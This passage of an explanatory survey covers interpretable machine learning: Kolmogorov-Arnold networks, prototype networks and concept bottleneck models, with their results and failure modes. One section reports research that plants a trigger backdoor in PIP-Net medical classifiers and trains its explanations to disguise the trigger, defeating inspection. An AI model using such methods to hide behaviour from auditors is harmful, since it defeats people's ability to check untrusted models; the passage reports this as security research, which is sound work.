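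Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, give two reasons why the standard software often goes wrong when it converts learned curves into formulas. It fits each edge function separately, and a flexible candidate such as a·sin(bx + c) + d can match many shapes, so small differences in the starting values or the spline determine which candidate is chosen. It also doesn't account for how later parts of the network use the curve's output. An error of 0.1 in a sum that enters an exponential changes the result by about 10%. When they varied the random start, the network's width, the penalty and the pruning schedule one at a time, minor changes often led to different functions and different final formulas.

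Choosing a named function for each learned curve is a search among separate options, so it is fragile in the same way as symbolic regression, which searches directly for a formula. This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' arguments for preferring KANs to symbolic regression, that gradual training is more robust than a search that either succeeds or fails.

Sovrano and colleagues' repair tests each candidate inside the whole network. It replaces the most important remaining edge function with one candidate, trains the entire network briefly, records the loss and restores the earlier state. After trying all the candidates, it keeps the one with the lowest loss before moving to the next edge. In their sweeps over physics formulas from a standard benchmark, this reduced the median test error by 99.8% in the best case, and the recovered formulas varied less from run to run. These problems have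 a known answer to recover, which real data may lack.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidates and 100 training steps per trial, three edge functions take 6,000 steps, while a small language model with 884,736 edge functions would take about 1.8 billion. A faster variant puts all the candidates on every edge from the start, learns during training how much to use each, and keeps only the strongest at the end. It performed competitively, but the slower method was usually better.

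### From three curves to sixteen million

The number of curves grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers. A single layer from 4,096 units to 4,096 units, a common width in language models, has 16,777,216 curves. Viewing a plot of each one for one second would take 194 days without a break. With five intervals and cubic splines, the layer has about 185 million parameters, compared with 17 million for an ordinary layer of the same width.

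Pruning may reduce the number of curves, but those in deeper layers can still be hard to read, because a curve is readable only if its input is. In a model of pneumonia risk, a first-layer curve might have age on its horizontal axis, which the reader understands. The horizontal axis of a second-layer curve is a sum of first-layer curves. An 80-year-old with normal blood pressure and a 40-year-old with very high blood pressure might both have a sum of 1.4, and the second-layer curve would treat them identically. In the example with exp(sin(πx) + y²), the reader can name the sum because it has two simple terms. With 46 inputs and ten hidden units per layer, each second-layer axis is a sum of 46 curves, and each third-layer axis is a sum of ten curves whose own axes are sums of 46.

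Every plot in such a network may still be exact. Of the five conditions, nativeness and agreement hold at any depth, but interpretation fails once nobody can describe what an axis measures. The reader is then like someone who has Lipton's short formula but doesn't know what its letters stand for. Additive models avoid this problem because they have only one layer of curves.

### Accuracy against ordinary networks

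Liu and colleagues' own results were strongest on problems with an exact formula behind them. On a Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, a two-layer KAN with about 100 parameters had an error of about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary network with about 10,000 parameters. On equations from Feynman's physics lectures, the two kinds of network performed about equally on average. Liu and colleagues warned that KANs typically took ten times as long to train, and that a solution with a symbolic formula might favour KANs.

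*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks at equal numbers of parameters and, separately, at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets, both audio data sets and one of two text data sets, with no clear winner on the other. On eight formula-fitting tasks, KANs did better on seven at equal numbers of parameters. At equal amounts of arithmetic, they did better on two, worse on one and equally well on the rest. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline curves in place of their fixed rule, these networks matched or beat the KANs on every formula. The KANs' advantage had come from the flexible curves, and putting a separate curve on each connection did not improve accuracy.

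Yu and colleagues also tested whether KANs forget less when they learn tasks one after another, as Liu and colleagues had suggested from a toy problem with a single input. They trained networks on handwritten digits in three successive groups. After the last group, a KAN with about 400,000 parameters got none of the digits in the first two groups right, while an ordinary network of the same size still got 74% of the first group and 65% of the second. Hou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accuracy, but mostly by combining earlier comparisons, so they add little independent evidence. In the results they collect, KANs are between 1.36 and 100 times slower.

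Liu and colleagues also argued that, for some functions, KANs can avoid the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of the required number of parameters to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They proved that if a function can be represented by smooth edge functions, the error of a cubic-spline KAN falls at least as fast as G⁻⁴, where G is the number of intervals in each spline. Doubling G therefore divides the error bound by 16, regardless of the number of inputs. They acknowledged that no method can escape the curse for smooth functions in general, and that the constant in their bound may depend on the number of inputs.

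Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, worked out how much the general case costs. They considered all functions of d inputs whose values and partial derivatives up to order n lie between −1 and 1. A spline KAN that can approximate every one of them to within ε needs at least

c · (ε0/ε)^(d/4n)

parameters, where c and ε0 do not depend on d. For n = 1 and an error of ε0/16, this equals c·2^d, so the minimum doubles with every additional input. Ordinary networks can also escape the curse on functions built from small parts, if their connections match the structure of the function, as other researchers had shown years before KANs. The favourable rate therefore comes from the function's structure and not from the KAN. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, KANs had a large advantage when each nonlinear part of the target used one input. The advantage shrank sharply when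 a part combined several inputs, and with few parameters the ordinary networks then often did better.

The defenders' best evidence comes from small scientific problems, which often have this kind of structure. Liu and colleagues used KANs to recover known relations in knot theory and the boundaries between phases of matter. According to the summary in *SW-KAN* (2026), a later version added units that multiply and tools for finding conserved quantities, and another team's KANs solved equations of solid mechanics more accurately than ordinary networks and trained in fewer steps. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that the ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and trained much faster.

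Outside physics, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 classification data sets, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results. The settings of the ordinary network may explain part of such disagreements. On a problem from magnetism, *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found that the KAN clearly outperformed an ordinary network with default settings, but had almost no lead after tuning of the ordinary network's learning rate and activation function. KANs used their parameters more efficiently between about 400 and 10,000 parameters, but they did not succeed more often in the same computing time. The case for KANs is thus strongest for networks of a few hundred or a few thousand parameters, which are also small enough that a scientist might be able to read them.

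### KAN layers in language models

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, an ordinary small network that processes the list of numbers at each position separately. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) replaces the feed-forward steps with KANs and separately tests the claims that researchers can inspect the curves and that KANs can replace ordinary layers without loss.

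For the first, Alves and Vicente trained a six-layer model with about 10 million parameters on 60,000 short exchanges in the persona of a fish. Each feed-forward step maps 384 numbers to 384 numbers, so the model has 6 × 384 × 384 = 884,736 edge functions. They computed all of them and found that about 88% were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. They could delete the least active 20 to 25% with almost no increase in loss, whereas deleting a random 10% did more harm than deleting the least active 30%. An ordinary network tolerated the removal of a similar share of its least active neurons equally well, so this tolerance isn't specific to KANs.

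Some of the apparent simplicity of the curves came from the splines. Alves and Vicente tried to fit each of the 50 most active curves in each layer with one of six simple functions. They fitted 93% of them almost perfectly, mostly with cubic polynomials. But the splines had only two intervals, so every curve was a mixture of the same six fixed functions, and 63% of the curves in an untrained network passed the same test. The share of curves fitted fell to 19% with five intervals and 13% with ten, although those models had only moderately higher losses. Alves and Vicente present the fits as a check on smoothness and do not claim to have found the laws behind the model's behaviour. A good fit could not provide such a law by itself, because the input to each curve is one unnamed number in the hidden state. The curves meet the nativeness criterion, but Alves and Vicente do not try to establish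 interpretation.

To test replacement, they trained models of about 13.8 million parameters on BabyLM, roughly 10 million words of speech, much of it addressed to children. They trained each of the four main designs from ten random starts. Each item in the BLiMP benchmark pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

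| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss (lower is better) | BLiMP (%) | BLiMP supplement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated ordinary layer (SwiGLU) | 3.770 | 63.03 | 54.11 |
| KAN with Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.77 | 53.95 |
| KAN with rational functions | 3.800 | 63.13 | 54.02 |
| Plain ordinary layer | 3.820 | 62.44 | 54.42 |

Both KANs had a lower loss than the plain layer, but neither had a lower loss than the gated layer common in current language models. On BLiMP, the rational KAN beat the plain layer by 0.7 points, the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the supplement, the plain layer had the highest score. All the models scored at chance on a third test, which measured basic world knowledge. Alves and Vicente conclude that the KANs have no consistent advantage.

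The two KANs in the table also differ from the kind whose curves Alves and Vicente had inspected, because they share their learned curves among groups of units. The Chebyshev version even has the same two weight matrices as an ordinary layer. The spline KAN, which has a separate curve on every connection, scored about 59% on BLiMP, some four points below the others, so the readable version was not the competitive one. The Chebyshev layer also ran 5.5 times slower than the ordinary one on an Nvidia graphics processor and 9.2 times slower on an Apple chip, despite doing almost the same amount of arithmetic.

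The larger runs went worse for KANs. At about 286 million parameters, after 2,520 training steps, the gated ordinary model needed 0.846 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, while two rational KANs needed 0.890 and 0.903. Training the better KAN to 5,040 steps brought it to 0.862, still worse than the ordinary model after half as many steps. Each result comes from a single run, and Alves and Vicente did not train the ordinary model for longer, so they leave open whether KANs could become competitive with more training or better code.

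## "This looks like that": prototype networks

A prototype network can classify photographs, where one curve per pixel would not help a reader. An ordinary neural network processes the pixels, and only the final steps are readable. In those steps, the prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. The explanation resembles a birdwatcher's: this head looks like the head of that sparrow, and this wing looks like its wing. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Rudin, a co-author, pointed to this kind of image classifier in 2018.

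### From photograph to score

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. The network turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The bird model has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. The model computes a score for each species in four steps.

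1. Distance. For each prototype and each of the 49 cells, the model adds up the squared differences between the two vectors' entries, which gives the squared distance d². If the vectors had only three entries, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.4), d² would be 0 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.
2. Similarity. The model converts each d² to log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, a d² of 0.1 gives about 2.40 and a d² of 1 gives about 0.69. An exact match gives 9.21, the highest possible value.
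3. Best match. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Sum. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each species and adds up the products, with no constant. The usual formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

Take an imaginary model with only two species and four prototypes, and a photograph that gives these distances:

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
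|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 |

The clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.50 and Brewer's sparrow 1.10, which give probabilities of about 92% and 8%. In Chen and colleagues' own example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to one of its wing. With the same ε, the squared distances would be about 0.0014 and 0.012.

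### Tying prototypes to real photographs

An earlier prototype network compared whole images and needed a second network to draw its prototypes, but the drawings looked unrealistic when the training images were natural photographs. ProtoPNet doesn't need to draw its prototypes because training makes each one identical to part of a real photograph.

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional network and the prototypes are trained together. The loss combines the usual classification loss with a "cluster" term, which is lower when each training photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species, and a "separation" term, which is lower when all its cells are far from the prototypes of other species. The last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

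The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species. The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5s towards zero. In the table above, a weight of −0.5 for the Brewer's sparrow head would take 0.35 off the clay-coloured sparrow's score. Chen and colleagues want few negative terms because they amount to identifying a bird by what it is not.

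Projection changes the model, but Chen and colleagues prove that it does not change the prediction for a correctly classified photograph if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. Under these conditions, projection lowers the right species' score, or raises a wrong one's, by at most m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the movement. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per species the bound is at least 6.9. Because the right score can fall while a wrong one rises, the leading species must be ahead by at least 13.9 for the guarantee to hold, which means odds of more than a million to one over the runner-up. The theorem does not cover less certain predictions, so measured accuracy is better evidence that projection does little harm.

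Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets from six standard convolutional networks and compared each with the original network on photographs cropped to the bird. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.2% with ResNet-34 but rose from 75.1% to 78.0% with VGG-19, and the largest loss was 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. On uncropped photographs, three models scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and their combination scored 80.8%.

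### What the sum guarantees

Nativeness holds for the similarities because they are part of the computation. Agreement holds exactly, because deleting the clay-coloured sparrow's head from the table lowers that species' score by 2.40. The last layer has no constant, so the products add up to the whole score, and a reader who looks at all of them gets full coverage.

These guarantees apply only from the similarities onward, because the convolutional network that produces the cell vectors is as hard to read as any other. A small d² means only that two vectors are close together in the network's internal space. The design also depends on the corresponding parts of the two photographs looking alike to a person, and for the same reason that the vectors are close. In terms of the five conditions, this assumption is a matter of interpretation, with a picture in place of a written card.

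The picture also doesn't show which aspect of the photograph matters. If the model matches two red wings, the user cannot tell whether colour, shape or feather pattern made them similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. This may help users, but ProtoPNet was designed to make such post-hoc explanations unnecessary.

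### Moving a head to a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image patches that are similar for ProtoPNet also look similar to people, and vice versa. Both should hold for the network's explanations to make sense.

For the first direction, they took correctly classified bird photographs and searched for pixel changes, of at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, that would move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph and the stomach in the altered one, with an even higher similarity. A person could not see the difference, and the species prediction in their examples stayed correct. On 200 photographs per network, the method succeeded for 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. They counted a photograph as a success if they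 could move the best match of any of its five most similar prototypes to any other location, so the rate for one chosen prototype and one chosen place could be lower.

They also trained networks on deliberately altered images, a standard defence against such attacks. This cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

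In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species alone. Such a pattern could arise by accident if the pictures came from different sources. Three networks trained on this collection classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the test set had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when none of the test photographs were compressed. When the researchers removed the compression from a photograph, its similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and a different prototype often became the best match. The networks had evidently used traces of compression to identify species, although their explanations showed heads and wings.

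The compression result is more worrying for practice, since a hospital's scanners may leave traces that a doctor cannot see, but it is also easier to fix. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training photograph a 50% chance of compression, and the similarities became much more stable, though not completely. Compared with training on uncompressed photographs alone, accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose from 75.8% to 76.3% for ResNet-18 and fell from 79.6% to 77.7% for ResNet-34 and from 76.4% to 76.3% for VGG-19. But someone has to suspect compression before applying this remedy, and nobody could tell from the prototypes that it was a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

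### The highlighted patch and the pixels behind it

To show users where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet's software enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. This assumes that each cell depends only on the part of the photograph beneath it, but in a deep convolutional network each cell depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field.

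Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that the similarity score for a prototype can depend on pixels outside the highlighted region. A rectangle around a bird's head may suggest that the head produced the score, even though changing the branch behind the bird alters it. A user who relies on the rectangle will then wrongly predict the effect of such a change. The explanation matches the computation in the last layer but not how the model responds to changes in the photograph. They also propose measures of this mismatch and a method that compensates for it in existing models.

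*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates the exact receptive field of every unit and restricts the network so that each field covers only a part of the object. The region shown is then the region that produced the similarity. A field that is too small or too large can reduce accuracy, so the paper looks for a middle range that also yields recognisable parts.

### Later designs and what they repair

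Many successors change the shape or number of the prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes Gen-ProtoPNet, which uses patches larger than one cell, and XProtoNet, in which a prototype can match an area of any size. These changes make the parts more natural, since a bird's wing rarely fits one square of a fixed grid. Other designs shorten the explanation. ProtoPShare merges prototypes after training so that species can share them, and ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree.

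ProtoPool shares prototypes among species from the start. Each species has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns each slot one prototype from a common pool. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the grid from its highest, so a prototype that matches the whole photograph about equally well, such as a patch of sky, gets a low value.

PIP-Net addresses the mismatch between what the network treats as similar and what a person does. For each image patch, it computes shares that add up to 1, one for each prototype, instead of storing prototype vectors. During training, it receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and an alignment loss is lower when both versions of a patch belong to the same prototype. The loss for a patch is −log of the sum, over all prototypes, of the product of the two versions' shares.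 If there are two prototypes and the versions have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the loss is −log(0.74) ≈ 0.30. If the second version has shares of (0.1, 0.9), the loss is −log(0.18) ≈ 1.71. Training teaches the network to ignore differences that a person would also ignore, provided the designers included them among the alterations. A further term keeps all the prototypes in use, since the network could otherwise assign every patch to the same one.

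PIP-Net has no stored vectors to project. It shows users the training patches on which a prototype's share is highest, but does not use these patches to classify new images. It therefore gives up ProtoPNet's exact link between a prototype and a real photograph to better match human perception.

### The 2025 comparison

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures, 13 of them new. They built all three on the same ResNet-50 network with a 7 × 7 grid and trained them on four data sets. Two were the usual collections of birds and cars. The third showed animals against different backgrounds in the training and test photographs, and the task in the fourth was to identify visible attributes of animals, such as stripes. The table gives some of the results for birds and cars.

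| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes in use for birds | Prototypes active per bird photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 82.6% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 83.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 85.8% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet's typical explanation lists a handful of prototypes and leaves out more than a thousand others that are also active, meaning their similarity is more than a tenth of the highest one. Most of these have practically no effect on the score for any given species, because about 99.3% of the last layer's weights are close to zero. That leaves about 14 prototypes per species, so a patient reader could check the full sum for one species, but comparing all 200 would take about 2,800 multiplications.

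Chen and colleagues reported that a prototype's closest matches generally show the same thing, such as the heads of one species of albatross. Schlinge and colleagues measured which parts of the bird each prototype covered across the whole test set and found little consistency in any of the models, though PIP-Net did slightly better. A prototype usually made sense within a single photograph but corresponded to several different parts across many photographs. Both findings can be true if the closest matches look alike and the weaker ones do not. A user who looks at only a few of the closest matches would then think the prototype is more consistent than it is.

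They also altered the photographs' brightness, colour and sharpness and added noise and mild JPEG compression. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable, as expected from its alignment loss. Noise added outside the highlighted areas affected all the models to some extent, but PIP-Net the least. In the example images, however, PIP-Net's prototypes focused on the background more in the two animal data sets than in the bird and car data sets, while ProtoPool's did the opposite.

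Chen and colleagues had proposed deleting prototypes that match background. In the new comparison, deleting them removed only about 5% of ProtoPNet's bird prototypes and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Schlinge and colleagues take the drop as a sign that background prototypes still matter to the classification, but the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The ProtoPNet and ProtoPool models that Schlinge and colleagues trained are 5% to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than those in the original papers, and their PIP-Net models are about 8% less accurate. They attribute this to their settings, such as shorter prototype vectors and a coarser grid for PIP-Net, and say they wanted to see whether the readable properties survive imperfect training. Better-trained models might have more consistent prototypes. Most published results also depend on cropping the photographs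 to the object beforehand. According to *ProtoMask* (2025), which uses outlines of objects to guide the prototypes, leaving out the cropping lowered the performance of every model but one.

### Birds that look like cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) deliberately attacked the newer designs. They first targeted ProtoViT, which applies Chen and colleagues' method to a vision transformer, a transformer whose tokens are small squares of an image. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four squares, and its similarity to a new image can be as high as 4.

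Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT to recognise the 200 bird species, then replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs. They then trained the model a little more so that its last layer could adapt. They repeated the experiment with photographs of 13 other bird species. The table shows the accuracy on birds, averaged over five runs.

| Transformer inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
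|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The DeiT-Small model with car prototypes identified a bird called the least auklet mainly by matching its eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings to black car doors and blue feathers to blue paint.

The explanation's arithmetic is still exact in these models. Each score is the sum of the weighted similarities, and the network's vectors for the eye and the headlight really are close. But the experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a model's prototypes are meaningful, since the network can separate species almost as well by their distance from pieces of cars. A person would also see some of the resemblances, such as those based on colour, but an ornithologist would not use them. Baniecki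 and Biecek point out that the last layer's weights may account for much of the accuracy, and they call for research that separates the weights' contribution from that of the similarities.

Users would immediately notice something wrong if they saw whole photographs of cars, but small patches are harder to judge, and prototypes from unfamiliar bird species would look normal. People also tend to see a resemblance once a display suggests one. The user study HIVE examined this confirmation bias. The obvious safeguard is to publish the source photograph for every prototype and check that it belongs to the right species. PIP-Net is immune to this attack because it has no projection step.

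The second attack gave PIP-Net a backdoor, which makes a model change its prediction whenever an image contains a certain trigger. Baniecki and Biecek used models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They added a small patch to one corner of each training image, reversed the label, and continued training on both the original and the altered images. In the "disguising" version, the loss also penalized differences between the model's explanations of the original and altered images. The "red herring" version omitted this penalty, so the explanation could shift towards evidence for the wrong answer.

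The disguised backdoor changed the prediction for between 75% and 91% of images with a trigger, depending on the network and the type of image. The red herring did so for between 78% and 97%. Accuracy on normal images mostly fell by a few points or less, and it hardly changed for ConvNeXt on skin lesions. In successful cases, the explanation highlighted ordinary-looking parts of the lesion or bone instead of the trigger, though in some failed cases it highlighted the trigger. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not have exposed the backdoor either, because the training patches that illustrate them contain no triggers.

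Any neural network can carry a backdoor, and this attack requires control over training. The result still matters to anyone who hopes to use the explanations to check the safety of a model from an untrusted source, because an attacker can train the explanation along with the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to abstain on unfamiliar images. When they gave the medical models photographs of birds, the models classed about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained.

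Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and suggest concept bottlenecks, which use labelled variables, as a more secure alternative. This is too strong for the last layer, where a reader can check every number, but fair for the slogan's claim that "this looks like that". They also complain that researchers have mostly used images of birds and cars. Without prototype networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of many kinds of object, researchers cannot run the usual robustness tests on them.

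### Prototypes for text

Prototype language models apply the same idea to text. A language model turns a passage into a vector and classifies the passage by how similar the vector is to stored prototypes. The explanation for calling a film review negative, for example, might be that it resembles certain negative reviews in the training data.

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, found that current prototypical models are not faithful. Starting from a set of axioms for faithfulness, they identified two points in the architecture where the explanation can differ from what the model computes. They report that their two-part repair, Faithful Alignment, makes the explanations faithful without reducing performance on a variety of tasks.

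The examples that a prototype network shows users can differ from the prototypes it uses in its calculations. Suppose training has adjusted a prototype vector freely, and the software displays the nearest training review, which lies at a squared distance of 0.3 from it. A new review could be very close to the prototype but much less close to the displayed review. ProtoPNet, an image model, includes a projection step to remove this discrepancy by making each prototype identical to the vector of a training example.

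Projection and similar repairs cannot ensure that two passages with similar vectors resemble each other in a way a reader would recognise. The passages might share a topic, a writing style or just a length. Baniecki and Biecek cite tests in which researchers altered texts to mislead prototype networks. Training on altered examples made the networks more robust, as it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests on bird images.

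## Predicting through named concepts: concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of variables that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. Baniecki and Biecek suggested this design in place of prototype networks. Versions for faces and animals date from 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

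### From image to concepts to answer

In a concept bottleneck model, a network g estimates the concepts c from the input x, such as an X-ray, and a second, usually much smaller network f predicts the answer y from those estimates. To build one from an ordinary image network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per concept.

Training needs images that people have labelled with both the answer and the concepts. The concept loss measures how far the estimates are from the true concepts, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the true answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

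- Independent training fits g to the true concepts, and separately fits f to predict answers from the true concepts. In use, f receives g's estimates, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The setting λ determines how much the concept loss counts toward the total loss. With a task loss of 0.5 and a concept loss of 2, the total is 2.5 if λ is 1 but only 0.52 if λ is 0.01, so at the lower setting correcting the concepts reduces the total by at most 0.02.

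Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as joint space narrowing. In the second, it identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives each model's typical error in the knee grade (the root mean square error) and the share of birds it misidentified.

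| Model | Knee grade (error) | Bird species (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 97% of the bird attributes right. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same attributes from the ordinary network after training, they got 91% right.

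### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who disagrees with the model's estimate of a concept can overwrite it and see how the answer changes. Suppose a model computes a knee grade as 0.8 times the narrowing score plus 0.6 times the bone spur score. With scores of 2 and 1, the grade is 2.2. If a radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls to 1.6. Such an edit does not predict what would happen if the patient's condition changed. Swelling may be a good clue to arthritis, for example, even if reducing it would not cure the disease.

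Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, because its second stage had learned from true concept values. But a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, which suggests that its variables did not represent the concepts they were named after.

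Corrections also helped on birds, though it took several to make a large difference. The joint bird model benefited only after Koh and colleagues changed the input to its last layer from raw scores to probabilities, which raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. They also gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote.

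### How a concept comes to carry more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier of cats and dogs. A simplified version has a single concept, "has fur", which is true of both animals, so a model that used only that fact would have to guess. But if g gives 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, the last layer can compute the score 100c − 85, which is 5 for cats and −5 for dogs. It then assigns a probability of more than 99% to the right animal. Both concept values round to "present", so the user sees only that the animal has fur.

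Joint training encourages this trick because it can lower the total loss. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which is 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.223 at 0.8. If cats and dogs are equally common, lowering the value for dogs from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the average concept loss by 0.059. The task loss falls from 0.693, the loss from giving each animal a probability of 0.5, to 0.007. The leak therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 12. Koh and colleagues used 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

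It also makes corrections harmful. If a user looks at a photograph of a dog, sees 0.8 and changes it to the true value of 1, the score will rise to 15 and the model will classify the dog as a cat with near certainty.

Nativeness holds in this model because the last layer uses the concept. Agreement is exact because raising the concept by 0.1 always adds 10 to the score, and coverage is complete because nothing else enters the sum. Interpretation fails because the variable is labeled "has fur" on the card but encodes the species. Validity holds for changes between 0.8 and 0.9 but not for the user's correction to 1, because no training image produced that value.

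Under the formal criterion in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), this kind of leakage occurs when the estimated concept has more mutual information with the answer than the true concept does. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much information one variable gives about another. The true value of "has fur" gives 0 bits about the species, while the leaky estimate gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species.

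### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

If a model used only its named concepts, removing most of them would make its predictions much worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee-grading models with one concept each. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, so the joint models were getting most of their information elsewhere. The errors of sequential and independent models were much closer to those from the true concept.

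Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps of the pixels that mattered to each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in the independent model. This is weaker evidence, since they concede that heat maps may be unsuited to showing what a concept depends on. A less troubling explanation is that the network may recognise the species and infer the wing pattern from it, because all birds of a species have the same labels.

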